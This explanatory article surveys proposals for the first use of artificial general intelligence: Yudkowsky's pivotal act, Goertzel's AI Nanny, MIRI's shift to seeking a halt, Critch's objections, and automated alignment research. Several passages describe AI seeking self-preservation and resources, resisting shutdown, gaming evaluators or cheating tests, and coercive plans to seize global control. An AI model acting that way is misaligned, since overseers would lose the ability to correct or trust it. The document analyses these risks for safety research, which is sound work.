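# Which field the first artificial general intelligence should be applied to

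## What does choosing a first use for AGI mean, and why might the order matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and people disagree about whether such a system already exists. Its first use is the task or field that gets priority in how the most capable general system is designed, how its computing power is allocated, or who gets access to it. Writers have disagreed for more than twenty years about what that use should be. Some want the first AGI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival. Others want it to work on the safety of its successors, defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, medicine, basic science, or helping people to reason and agree.

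### The basic terms

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold, for example, to predict the structures of proteins. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) described every AI system then in existence as narrow, and defined AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a more exact threshold. It plans for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet the 2018 definition but not the 2025 one, which probably explains some of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived.

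A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to put breadth and level into one number. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, the intelligence of an agent π is

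Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so that simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula works as a definition and not as an exam. Everitt and his co-authors take a practical point from it. If two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

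That is why alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, comes up in every proposal for a first use. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from misuse, in which a person tells it to cause harm. Choosing a benign field does not solve either problem. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system would not acquire good goals merely by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also argued that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, which is called instrumental convergence. Everitt and colleagues list these means as self-improvement, self-preservation, preserving current goals, and acquiring resources. On this view, an AGI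 with the goal of curing cancer has much the same reason to gather computers and avoid being switched off as one with the goal of winning a war. Everitt and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as an agent that might rewrite its own goals to always honour contracts if that made others more willing to deal with it.

### Two readings of the question

"What should the first AGI be for?" can mean two things. People might build a system within one field and have it become general there (the development reading), or they might already have a general system and decide which field it should work in (the allocation reading).

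The development reading rests on a plausible incentive to widen specialised tools. A hospital with a program for reading scans would find it more useful if it could also read the patient's notes, and more useful still if it could plan the treatment. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen worry that this incentive will be too strong to resist. Some arguments for starting with medicine or defence rely on it, since both fields already run many narrow systems. Two proposals for stopping dangerous AI also set the system's purpose at the design stage, though nobody expects the system to become general by doing the job. One is Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny, which *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes as a global control system that does not improve itself and can prevent the creation of dangerous AIs. The other is Eliezer Yudkowsky's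 task-directed AGI, built to carry out limited, specified tasks.

Most of the remaining proposals assume allocation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put it most plainly in a talk reported in The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026): "Step one: solve intelligence. Step two: use it to solve everything else." Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever's plan at OpenAI for automated alignment research needs a capable general system to assign to the work. Dario Amodei's hopes for medicine also depend on such a system, as do most schemes for AI-assisted defence (Vitalik Buterin's is the best known) or for better collective reasoning, such as the one by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The DeepMind safety plan falls in between. Shah and his co-authors say that developers could specialise their approach to build a system that does safety research,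 though this is not their main aim.

Events have supported the allocation reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that predicting text is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it learns so much about the world that people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. If he is right, AI became general through language, a field that none of these writers had proposed, and the question of where to develop the first general system is largely settled. Developers can still choose how to train each new model further and where to use its labour.

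### Why the order could matter

Software can run in many copies, so a general system could work on medicine and physics at the same time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman describe AI as already speeding up science, enabling new businesses, helping to find treatments and strengthening national security. But computing power and the skilled people who direct and check the work are still scarce, and companies restrict access to their most capable models. Choosing a first use therefore means deciding which field gets priority for these resources and for access to the models. There are four reasons to think this choice matters.

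Some tasks lose their value if they come late. A system for preventing dangerous AI is worth little once somebody has built such an AI. Turchin and colleagues point out that a method for making one AI safe does nothing about the others, and they warn that one organisation may understand safety well while another builds the AI. Proving a theorem can usually wait. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for more than 160 years, and the delay harmed nobody. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude.

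Other work makes whatever follows it safer or easier. Supervising a system more capable than oneself is hard, and Shah and colleagues expect it to get harder as the gap widens, so they intend to use AI for part of the supervision. Progress on that would benefit every later use. Mathematics has a more modest example. Over several years, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that a computer can check. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses how heavily the new proof depended on it.

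Tasks also differ in the dangerous abilities they require. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that frontier models which could cure diseases could also help someone design pathogens, a property known as dual use. Stopping rival AI projects around the world would require the ability to act inside other people's laboratories. Even pure mathematics may carry such risks, according to Yudkowsky. In remarks quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

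Finally, early use may shape the system and the institutions around it. Training a model for one kind of work might give it habits that persist after that work ends, which experiments could test. Turchin and colleagues see the main danger in the idea of using the first AI to take over the world, because it gives states a motive to militarise AI. They are more hopeful about a concentrated first project that takes safety seriously, like the Manhattan Project, whose scientists wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They say later programmes were less careful, and that the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops. This evidence is only a few anecdotes, and the Manhattan Project also gave other states a weapon to copy.

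The speed of progress affects all four. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will produce more and better AI, which will automate more research, in a runaway loop. A field given the system six months early might then be able to use it before it becomes much harder to supervise, while a field that waited six months would lose little calendar time. That would favour doing protective work before beneficial work that can wait, provided the early system is good enough to do the protective work.

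### Four tests for a proposal

The proposals have little in common, so comparing them requires criteria that apply to all: what ability the task requires, how easily people can check the output, how much harm failure could cause, and who gains.

A suitable first use for AGI is one that narrower systems can't handle but the first AGI can. AlphaFold predicted the structure of nearly every known protein without being general, so that job doesn't need an AGI. Monitoring AI development worldwide might require something close to superintelligence, which the first AGI would not have. Demanding tasks also require people to trust a very capable system before they have had much practice with a less capable one.

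Checkability is how easily and reliably people can tell whether an output is correct and safe. Mathematics is the best case. The formal version of Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations behind Lean and mathlib certified the classical result within a day. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, so people can verify a result without understanding it. Marcus argues that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere. The worst case is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, and whose answers survive human scrutiny, which Shah and colleagues use as an example of misalignment. Such a system could mislead people most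 easily in fields where experts judge the output by eye.

The harm from failure varies just as widely. A false proof wastes some mathematicians' time. If an AI agent running a power grid has no record that a line needs maintenance, it may overload the line and black out a region, but engineers can then repair the line. If a system with power over the whole world failed, there might be nobody able to repair the damage.

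Who benefits depends partly on the field and partly on who owns the AI. DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away, and Hassabis thinks companies should not commercialise basic science, though he sees a commercial opportunity downstream in drug discovery. At the other extreme, in a scenario listed by Turchin and colleagues, a superpower creates the first AI and gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

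### How things stand in late 2026

General models now serve all of these fields, but people disagree about whether to call them AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

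The most careful argument that AGI is here, which does not depend on Astra, is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). As Erika Johnson reported for the university, they set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and revolutionary discovery. They find that current models meet the first two and that few humans meet the third. They add that a machine need not be able to do every intellectual task, because no single person can.

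Hassabis uses a stricter standard for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported that in October he estimated AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. The previous December he had said five to ten years. Earlier in 2026 he had said that models fell short of AGI because they do not keep learning from experience, lose track of details over long tasks, and still make elementary errors of logic.

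The Riemann proof shifted the argument from AGI to superintelligence. Elon Musk wrote on 22 November that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026), and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a similar view (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no machine can yet drive in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). His example counts against the claim that a machine can do everything a person can, but not against AGI as DeepMind defines it, which excludes physical tasks. Marcus denies that the proof shows even AGI, because Alpöge had to guide the work for months. That is a fair point about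 autonomy but a weaker one about ability, since Alpöge says that Claude often "outpaced" him. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI treats superintelligence as still to come and asks AI laboratories to agree on limits to it, but does not say where the first limit should lie or who would check (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

Until April 2026, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI made its rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies then dropped that clause, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI and that no independent panel remains to declare it. There will probably be no agreed day on which the first AGI exists and someone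 must choose its task. Companies and governments are already making that choice piece by piece, as they divide up computing power and decide who may use the strongest models.

### The main proposals

| Proposed first use | Proposer | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the world and delaying superintelligence (AI Nanny) | Ben Goertzel | 2012 |
| A pivotal act: one action that ends the period in which someone could destroy the world with AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | About 2015, restated 2022 |
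| Automated alignment research | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | 2023 |
| Defence against cyberattacks and pandemics | Vitalik Buterin | 2023 |
| Medicine and ageing | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024 |
| Basic science | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2010s, restated 2026 |
| Helping people to reason and coordinate | Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt | 2025 |
| Working out what humanity would want if it knew more | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2004 |

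## Should it first stop others from building dangerous AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, argued for years that the first careful group to build an AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. He reasoned that building a safe system does not stop a careless rival from finishing its own six months later.

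### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky laid out the steps in 2021, in a long written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*:

1. At some point AGI becomes possible, and people can then scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels.
2. In the best case, only a very few groups have it for the next three months to two years, and they can choose not to scale it far enough to destroy the world.
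3. After that too many groups have it, and one of them will scale it up.
4. Somebody must therefore use the early period to do something that prevents this.
5. People apparently can't do it unaided. If they could, they could do it today, and Yudkowsky knew of no such act.
6. The first group must use its AGI, and it should pick the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that is still enough.

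Yudkowsky calls the task a pivotal act. The term is older than the conversation, and its original definition is broader. Raemon (2022) points out in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that a 2015 article on the website Arbital applied it to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and warned against using it more loosely. A machine that could tell which mathematical statements are provable would not count, because it would be one of many things that help mathematics, which is one of many things that help alignment. A machine that uploaded human researchers, running working copies of their minds on computers, would count, because there would be no uploads without it and they could spend decades or centuries on alignment without hurrying. Raemon complains that people now use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years. One reader answered, reasonably,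 that a six-year delay is pivotal for a group with a second plan that needs six years.

Yudkowsky's usual example is to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, that spread through the open air and melt every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip used to train AI). He does not propose doing this, but uses it to illustrate how powerful an act would have to be to work and how much outrage it would cause. Machines loose in the open world would run into endless complications, and the developers would have to get the AGI's behaviour right in all of them, so he expects that an easier task exists. He told Ngo that he had one in mind but did not name it. He thinks any act strong enough to work, including that one, would be politically unacceptable.

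In 2022 he added that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that would stop every other project but that a system too weak to hurt anyone could carry out. He argued that preventing anyone on Earth from building an AGI takes a great deal of power, and that a system with that much power is not harmless. He doubted that developers could give a system the necessary ability while withholding related dangerous ones, just as they could not build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. Nor could they rely on practice, because nobody gets a thousand attempts at melting the world's GPUs. He said he would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought that existing methods would not achieve even that.

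Ngo asked whether an AI could become far better than people at intellectual work without pursuing goals in the world, and he suggested mathematics as the likely case. Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little, and that if proving theorems were enough to save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. Four years later, AI models reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which fits Ngo's expectation that an AI can become very good at mathematics well before it develops any drive to take over. But nobody has yet named a theorem whose proof would stop a rival laboratory. Ngo also suggested using the AGI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than nanotechnology because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail.

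### Building only what the task requires

The idea behind task-directed AGI is that if the first AGI has only one job, its builders can leave out whatever that job does not need. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reached this idea by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period to work out what it wants, and that somebody must first end the "acute risk period", in which an AGI could cause a catastrophe at any time. In MIRI's view, this will probably take some new technology, and the most likely way to get it soon enough is an AGI that automates a small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering, without having to decide what a good future looks like.

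MIRI called this system a "minimal aligned AGI" and later added a note to clarify that "minimal" refers to its abilities, because some readers took the phrase to mean a minimally aligned AGI. MIRI expected each extra ability to make alignment substantially harder, so it wanted developers to give the system as few abilities as possible and to over-engineer its safety.

The project needs a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, the ability to keep its research secret, and trustworthy leaders committed to the common good. Its developers must also be able to say which part of the system is working on which problem, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no hidden holes. MIRI wrote that it knew of no project that met all the organisational conditions. The requirement that developers understand the system has since become harder to meet, because the leading companies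 build very large neural networks, which they train first and try to understand afterwards.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on general systems, wanted a guardian with a much broader job. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed an AGI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence that would turn out well. He restated the idea in 2012. His case has five premises: nobody can practicably halt technological progress; small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less and less skill and money; people will be less and less able to watch those groups; a guardian is much easier to build than a superintelligence with reliably good effects; and a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel acknowledges that the last premise is a value judgement, not a prediction.

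The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level. It would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose its actions by calculating which of them best served a fixed set of goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
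- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common resources such as food and housing
- a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who believe that it is misreading its goals

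Goertzel calls the system "mildly superhuman", but he also puts it about as far above people as people are above apes, which is a large gap. He says the figure of 200 years is arbitrary. He concedes that installing a Nanny would require either one party to seize the power to do so without asking or the strongest governments to cooperate more closely than they do now.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon denied that a guardian would be so much easier to build. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, they argued in a paper that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that keeps its goodwill towards people however much it improves itself. Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this objection. He said that keeping goals fixed through radical self-modification is a deep problem, and that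 the Nanny avoids it by barely modifying itself. This saves some work, but a lot remains, because the Nanny still has to judge what a majority would oppose and accept correction while it controls the world's robots. Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded about misinterpretation, which he calls a tough problem without a perfect solution.

His optimism also depended on a guess that people would build AGI using designs such as OpenCog, in which engineers write the goals down explicitly. He allowed that an AGI could be harder to turn into a Nanny if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked. Current general models are trained on enormous amounts of text and contain no explicit list of goals for an engineer to edit, so the harder case now applies.

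Goertzel's answer to Omohundro's argument that AI systems would seek power also seems weak. He says the argument applies to systems competing with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. But the Nanny's instructions require it to stay more powerful than everyone else for up to 200 years, so it would hold that power whether or not it tended to seek it.

### Simpler guardians and uploaded minds

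Alexey Turchin objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He has suggested two ways to simplify it. One is a worldwide surveillance system that runs on narrow AI, which he calls AI police. It would predict what terrorists, other dangerous people and anyone building an unauthorised AGI were about to do, and stop them. Turchin cites China's more limited system for preventing ordinary crime as a forerunner. He imagines that the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other state, then extend the surveillance to everyone who might build an AGI. This system would be easier to control than the Nanny, but the political problems would be considerably worse. The militarisation that Turchin and his colleagues feared from plans to take over the world seems just as likely here.

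In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin also suggests putting an uploaded person in charge. He expects this to be less risky because an upload would differ less from other humans than an artificial mind would. He acknowledges that uploading technology is lagging, and he considers AI that imitates the brain's structure intrinsically dangerous. He therefore proposes, as a fallback, either a functional model of a human mind or a group of people equipped with narrow AI.

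Uploading human minds has also appealed to people who dislike the idea of a global guardian. An AGI could develop the technology, and thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers could then monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything went wrong. Nobody would have to destroy the world's hardware. The AGI would do a bounded engineering and neuroscience task, and human minds would then take over. But that task is far beyond what people can do now, and whoever controlled the AGI would choose whose minds to copy.

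Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since removed the AGI from this plan. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both believe people should not attempt technical alignment at their present cognitive ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. One reader objected that uploading and serious enhancement look many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI may be only a few years off. He added that breeding smarter people through embryo selection would take a century or two. Another reader thought the last AI models built before a pause could help with uploading research, which would return AI to the plan as a tool, but for a much less dangerous use.

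### Critch's objections and the replies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, who also works on AI safety, agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably would eventually cause it if the world let them all continue. But he denies that the first laboratory should therefore shut the others down by force. By force he means hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to attack their hardware, running machine-written media campaigns to get them closed, or threatening to do any of these.

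Most of the harm Critch describes happens before anyone carries out the plan. A laboratory with this plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They will work badly with other institutions and, as the team grows, with each other. Some will leave and tell others about the plan. Rival developers will then learn that the laboratory is prepared to invade their property, and may fear for their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the team gets a powerful system, the team will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

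Critch also thinks the laboratory doesn't have to do everything itself. Long before it has an AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. He wants humanity to have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan and build them.

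In a second post two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gave an example of how the same result could be reached by many actors together. He imagined an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He considers the process safer because it would not change the whole world at once.

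Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused. He asked who would run the global dictatorship in charge of the emitters, and said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are. Another reader pointed out that a device able to knock out a distant data centre on short notice is in effect a missile, and asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

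These replies seriously weaken the example, but they do less to weaken the distinction behind it, because it still matters who authorises the coercion. Rivals have less reason to panic about a measure that their own governments are introducing gradually, and governments can stop if an early part goes wrong. But governments might not start at all. One critic wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were greater than the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that this leaves out the trouble caused by years of intending to act before the act itself. Neither side could measure the two difficulties, so their disagreement depends on how much each expects from governments.

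A different objection, from a reader of Raemon's post, is that single heroic actions rarely make a complex system safe. Armed police could in principle have stopped the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nuclear power stations are safe because engineers have intervened at many points and added layers of protection. An opponent replied that AGI is so unlike earlier events that we can learn little from a general rule about complex systems. He may be right, but that novelty also makes it hard to know in advance which single act would be enough.

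Critch fears that the people who control the first AGI will act rashly, but Seth Herd, who writes about alignment strategy, doubts that they would act at all. They might hold back because they would have to risk war or prison based on a forecast, and waiting another month would nearly always look safer than attacking today. If they kept waiting, AGI would spread to other groups without anyone having decided that it should.

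### How MIRI gave up the plan

MIRI has changed course several times. It began in 2000 by trying to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong. In 2017, the year of the minimal aligned AGI plan, it started an ambitious programme of engineering research. Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed" by December 2020.

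In 2023 MIRI began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It wrote in its strategy update that until recently it had "much more hope" of stopping the spread of AGI with the help of an aligned AI than of getting such an agreement. It changed its view because it had lost more of its confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read piece on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

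If governments were not ready for a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in the update, arguing that in the longer run MIRI had more to contribute through research.

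MIRI's later statements are blunter. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it wrote of agreements to hold back frontier AI "for a very long time". In May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international suspension.

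A halt has the same purpose as a pivotal act, but governments would carry it out instead of the AGI. It also contradicts a step in the 2021 argument, that people cannot prevent the disaster unaided. MIRI's position changed because it had revised its view of what governments might do and of whether anyone could align the AGI that would otherwise have to act, not because of any new technology. MIRI does not list Critch's worry about frightening rivals among its reasons.

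### What the plan depends on

The proposal does badly on all four tests. It requires either too much ability or too little. Nanosystems that could hunt down every GPU are well beyond what an AGI of roughly human ability could be expected to design. Turchin's AI police would run on narrow systems, so they would not need an AGI. Uploading researchers' minds is the best-known candidate in between, but it may be no easier than nanotechnology.

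The work is also hard to check. Anyone could confirm that the chips had melted, but by then any mistake would have been made. A trial at one data centre would reveal little about how the system would behave with power over all of them, and a failure at full scale could do permanent, worldwide damage. The gains would go first to whoever gave the order, since a group that can stop every AGI project on Earth can stop many other things too. Goertzel tried to deal with this by giving his Nanny a time limit and a duty to respect majority opinion, but only the Nanny itself would enforce them.

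Yudkowsky could grant nearly all of this and reply that the alternative is extinction. His case therefore assumes that the leader is far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, but that its rivals are close enough behind to be an emergency. If several companies reach the same level within months of each other, the leader can't overpower the others, and trying to might start the conflict it hoped to prevent. If the lead lasts for years, there is time to show outsiders the evidence and bring in governments, as Critch suggests.

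The case for stopping others also requires attack to beat defence by a wide margin, so that one careless project could kill everyone even if others have capable, safe systems. A reader of Critch's post asked why a safe project in the lead could not protect people instead, by supplying vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals reach agreements. The reader later conceded that careful developers might fall behind careless ones because safety takes time and money.

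Slower progress would not remove the danger that Yudkowsky describes. He estimated in 2022 that five other groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group could, and a voluntary pause among the leaders would only postpone this while chips and algorithms kept improving. But a slower transition would make a unilateral strike less feasible and less necessary. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that powerful states overestimate what they would gain by getting there first, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives. If they are right about the gains, the first group to build an AGI may lack the power that a pivotal act requires.

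## Should it first work on making AI safe?

A developer that can't stop its rivals can still try to make the next generation of AI safe, and its first AGI might do much of the work. Jan Leike, who then ran OpenAI's alignment team, proposed this in 2022. He thought a permanent solution to alignment might be beyond human ability, so he suggested the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help people align more capable ones. He called this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job.

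In 2023 Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that alignment research, like many other kinds of work, is easier to evaluate than to produce. His optimism depended on this claim, which would mean that an AI system could propose hundreds of methods and people would only have to recognise the good ones. The system also would not have to act in the outside world, as a system for melting chips would.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines an alignment MVP more strictly, as AI labour that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is a better target than a safe superintelligence because it is no harder to build, and people who could build a safe superintelligence unaided would get there faster with its help. People who could never build a safe superintelligence alone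 might still manage the MVP. They could also stay in control of it, checking the research as it came out and stepping in when they saw a problem.

### OpenAI's superalignment plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. At the time, companies aligned their models mainly by having people rate the outputs, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models became much more intelligent than the people rating them. The team would therefore build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. In the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), AXRP's host described the last stage of the plan as "using it to solve the rest of the problem".

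To align the automated researcher itself, OpenAI planned three kinds of work:

- Training: AI systems would help people judge the output of other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model's behaviour on tasks that people can judge carries over to tasks that they can't.
- Validation: automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
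- Stress tests: the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI said that a solution would have to include enough evidence to convince other machine learning and safety researchers. It also pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

In a companion essay, Carlsmith uses two feedback loops to explain why he thinks the work is urgent. The capability loop is the runaway automation of AI research that Shah and colleagues also find plausible. In the safety loop, people use the systems they can handle safely to get better at handling more capable ones, which they can then use in the same way. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop, by producing better alignment methods, or to restrain it, by giving people better ways to assess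 risks and enforce a pause.

Human alignment researchers are few and slow. If AI does the capability research while people do the safety research, Carlsmith expects a disaster unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers hold back a great deal. Making safety the first use would mean giving it a large share of the AI labour, along with computing power and staff. He worries that developers won't invest enough even if the plan is technically sound, that they will use it as cover for building dangerous systems, and that the work will speed up capability research. The last worry is hard to dismiss because experiments in both fields require many of the same skills.

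Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a range of ability in which AI systems could radically improve safety work but would have no realistic way to overpower humanity, given the precautions people had taken. Better precautions widen the range, and AI systems could help with them, for example by securing software against a rogue AI or watching for signs of one. He calls the range above this the "spicy zone", where the systems could take over and people have to rely on them not wanting to.

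If developers can pause only briefly, Carlsmith would prefer that they do so in the sweet spot, because AI systems could then use the time to do safety work. He doesn't consider this decisive, because an early pause might make later ones easier by giving everyone practice, and people have good reason to doubt a company that races toward dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment.

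This plan doesn't need a single pivotal act. Like Critch, Carlsmith thinks many smaller contributions could add up to the same result, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

### If people can't judge the work

Carlsmith considers three objections fundamental. The one he discusses most is that people may be unable to evaluate an automated researcher's work. Even without hostile intent, the researcher might tailor its work to its evaluators' beliefs, cheat on the tests, or produce something nobody knows how to judge.

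People usually cope with this by judging the author as well as the work. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes and miss a bug that the employee has hidden, but the review is still useful if she has reason to trust the employee. She has less evidence that an AI system is trustworthy. AI can help check work by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by arguing both sides of it before a human judge, but Carlsmith doubts that this works for every question. He suspects that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers couldn't assess new research in string theory, however well AI systems divided it up or debated it.

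He first replies that developers initially need to judge only research as good as that of the best human researchers, not superhuman research. Those researchers already judge each other's work. He then sorts research into three kinds by how people assess it. In "number go up" work, they only need to check whether a precise score rose. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its results predict, and they have a good record of settling such questions. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.

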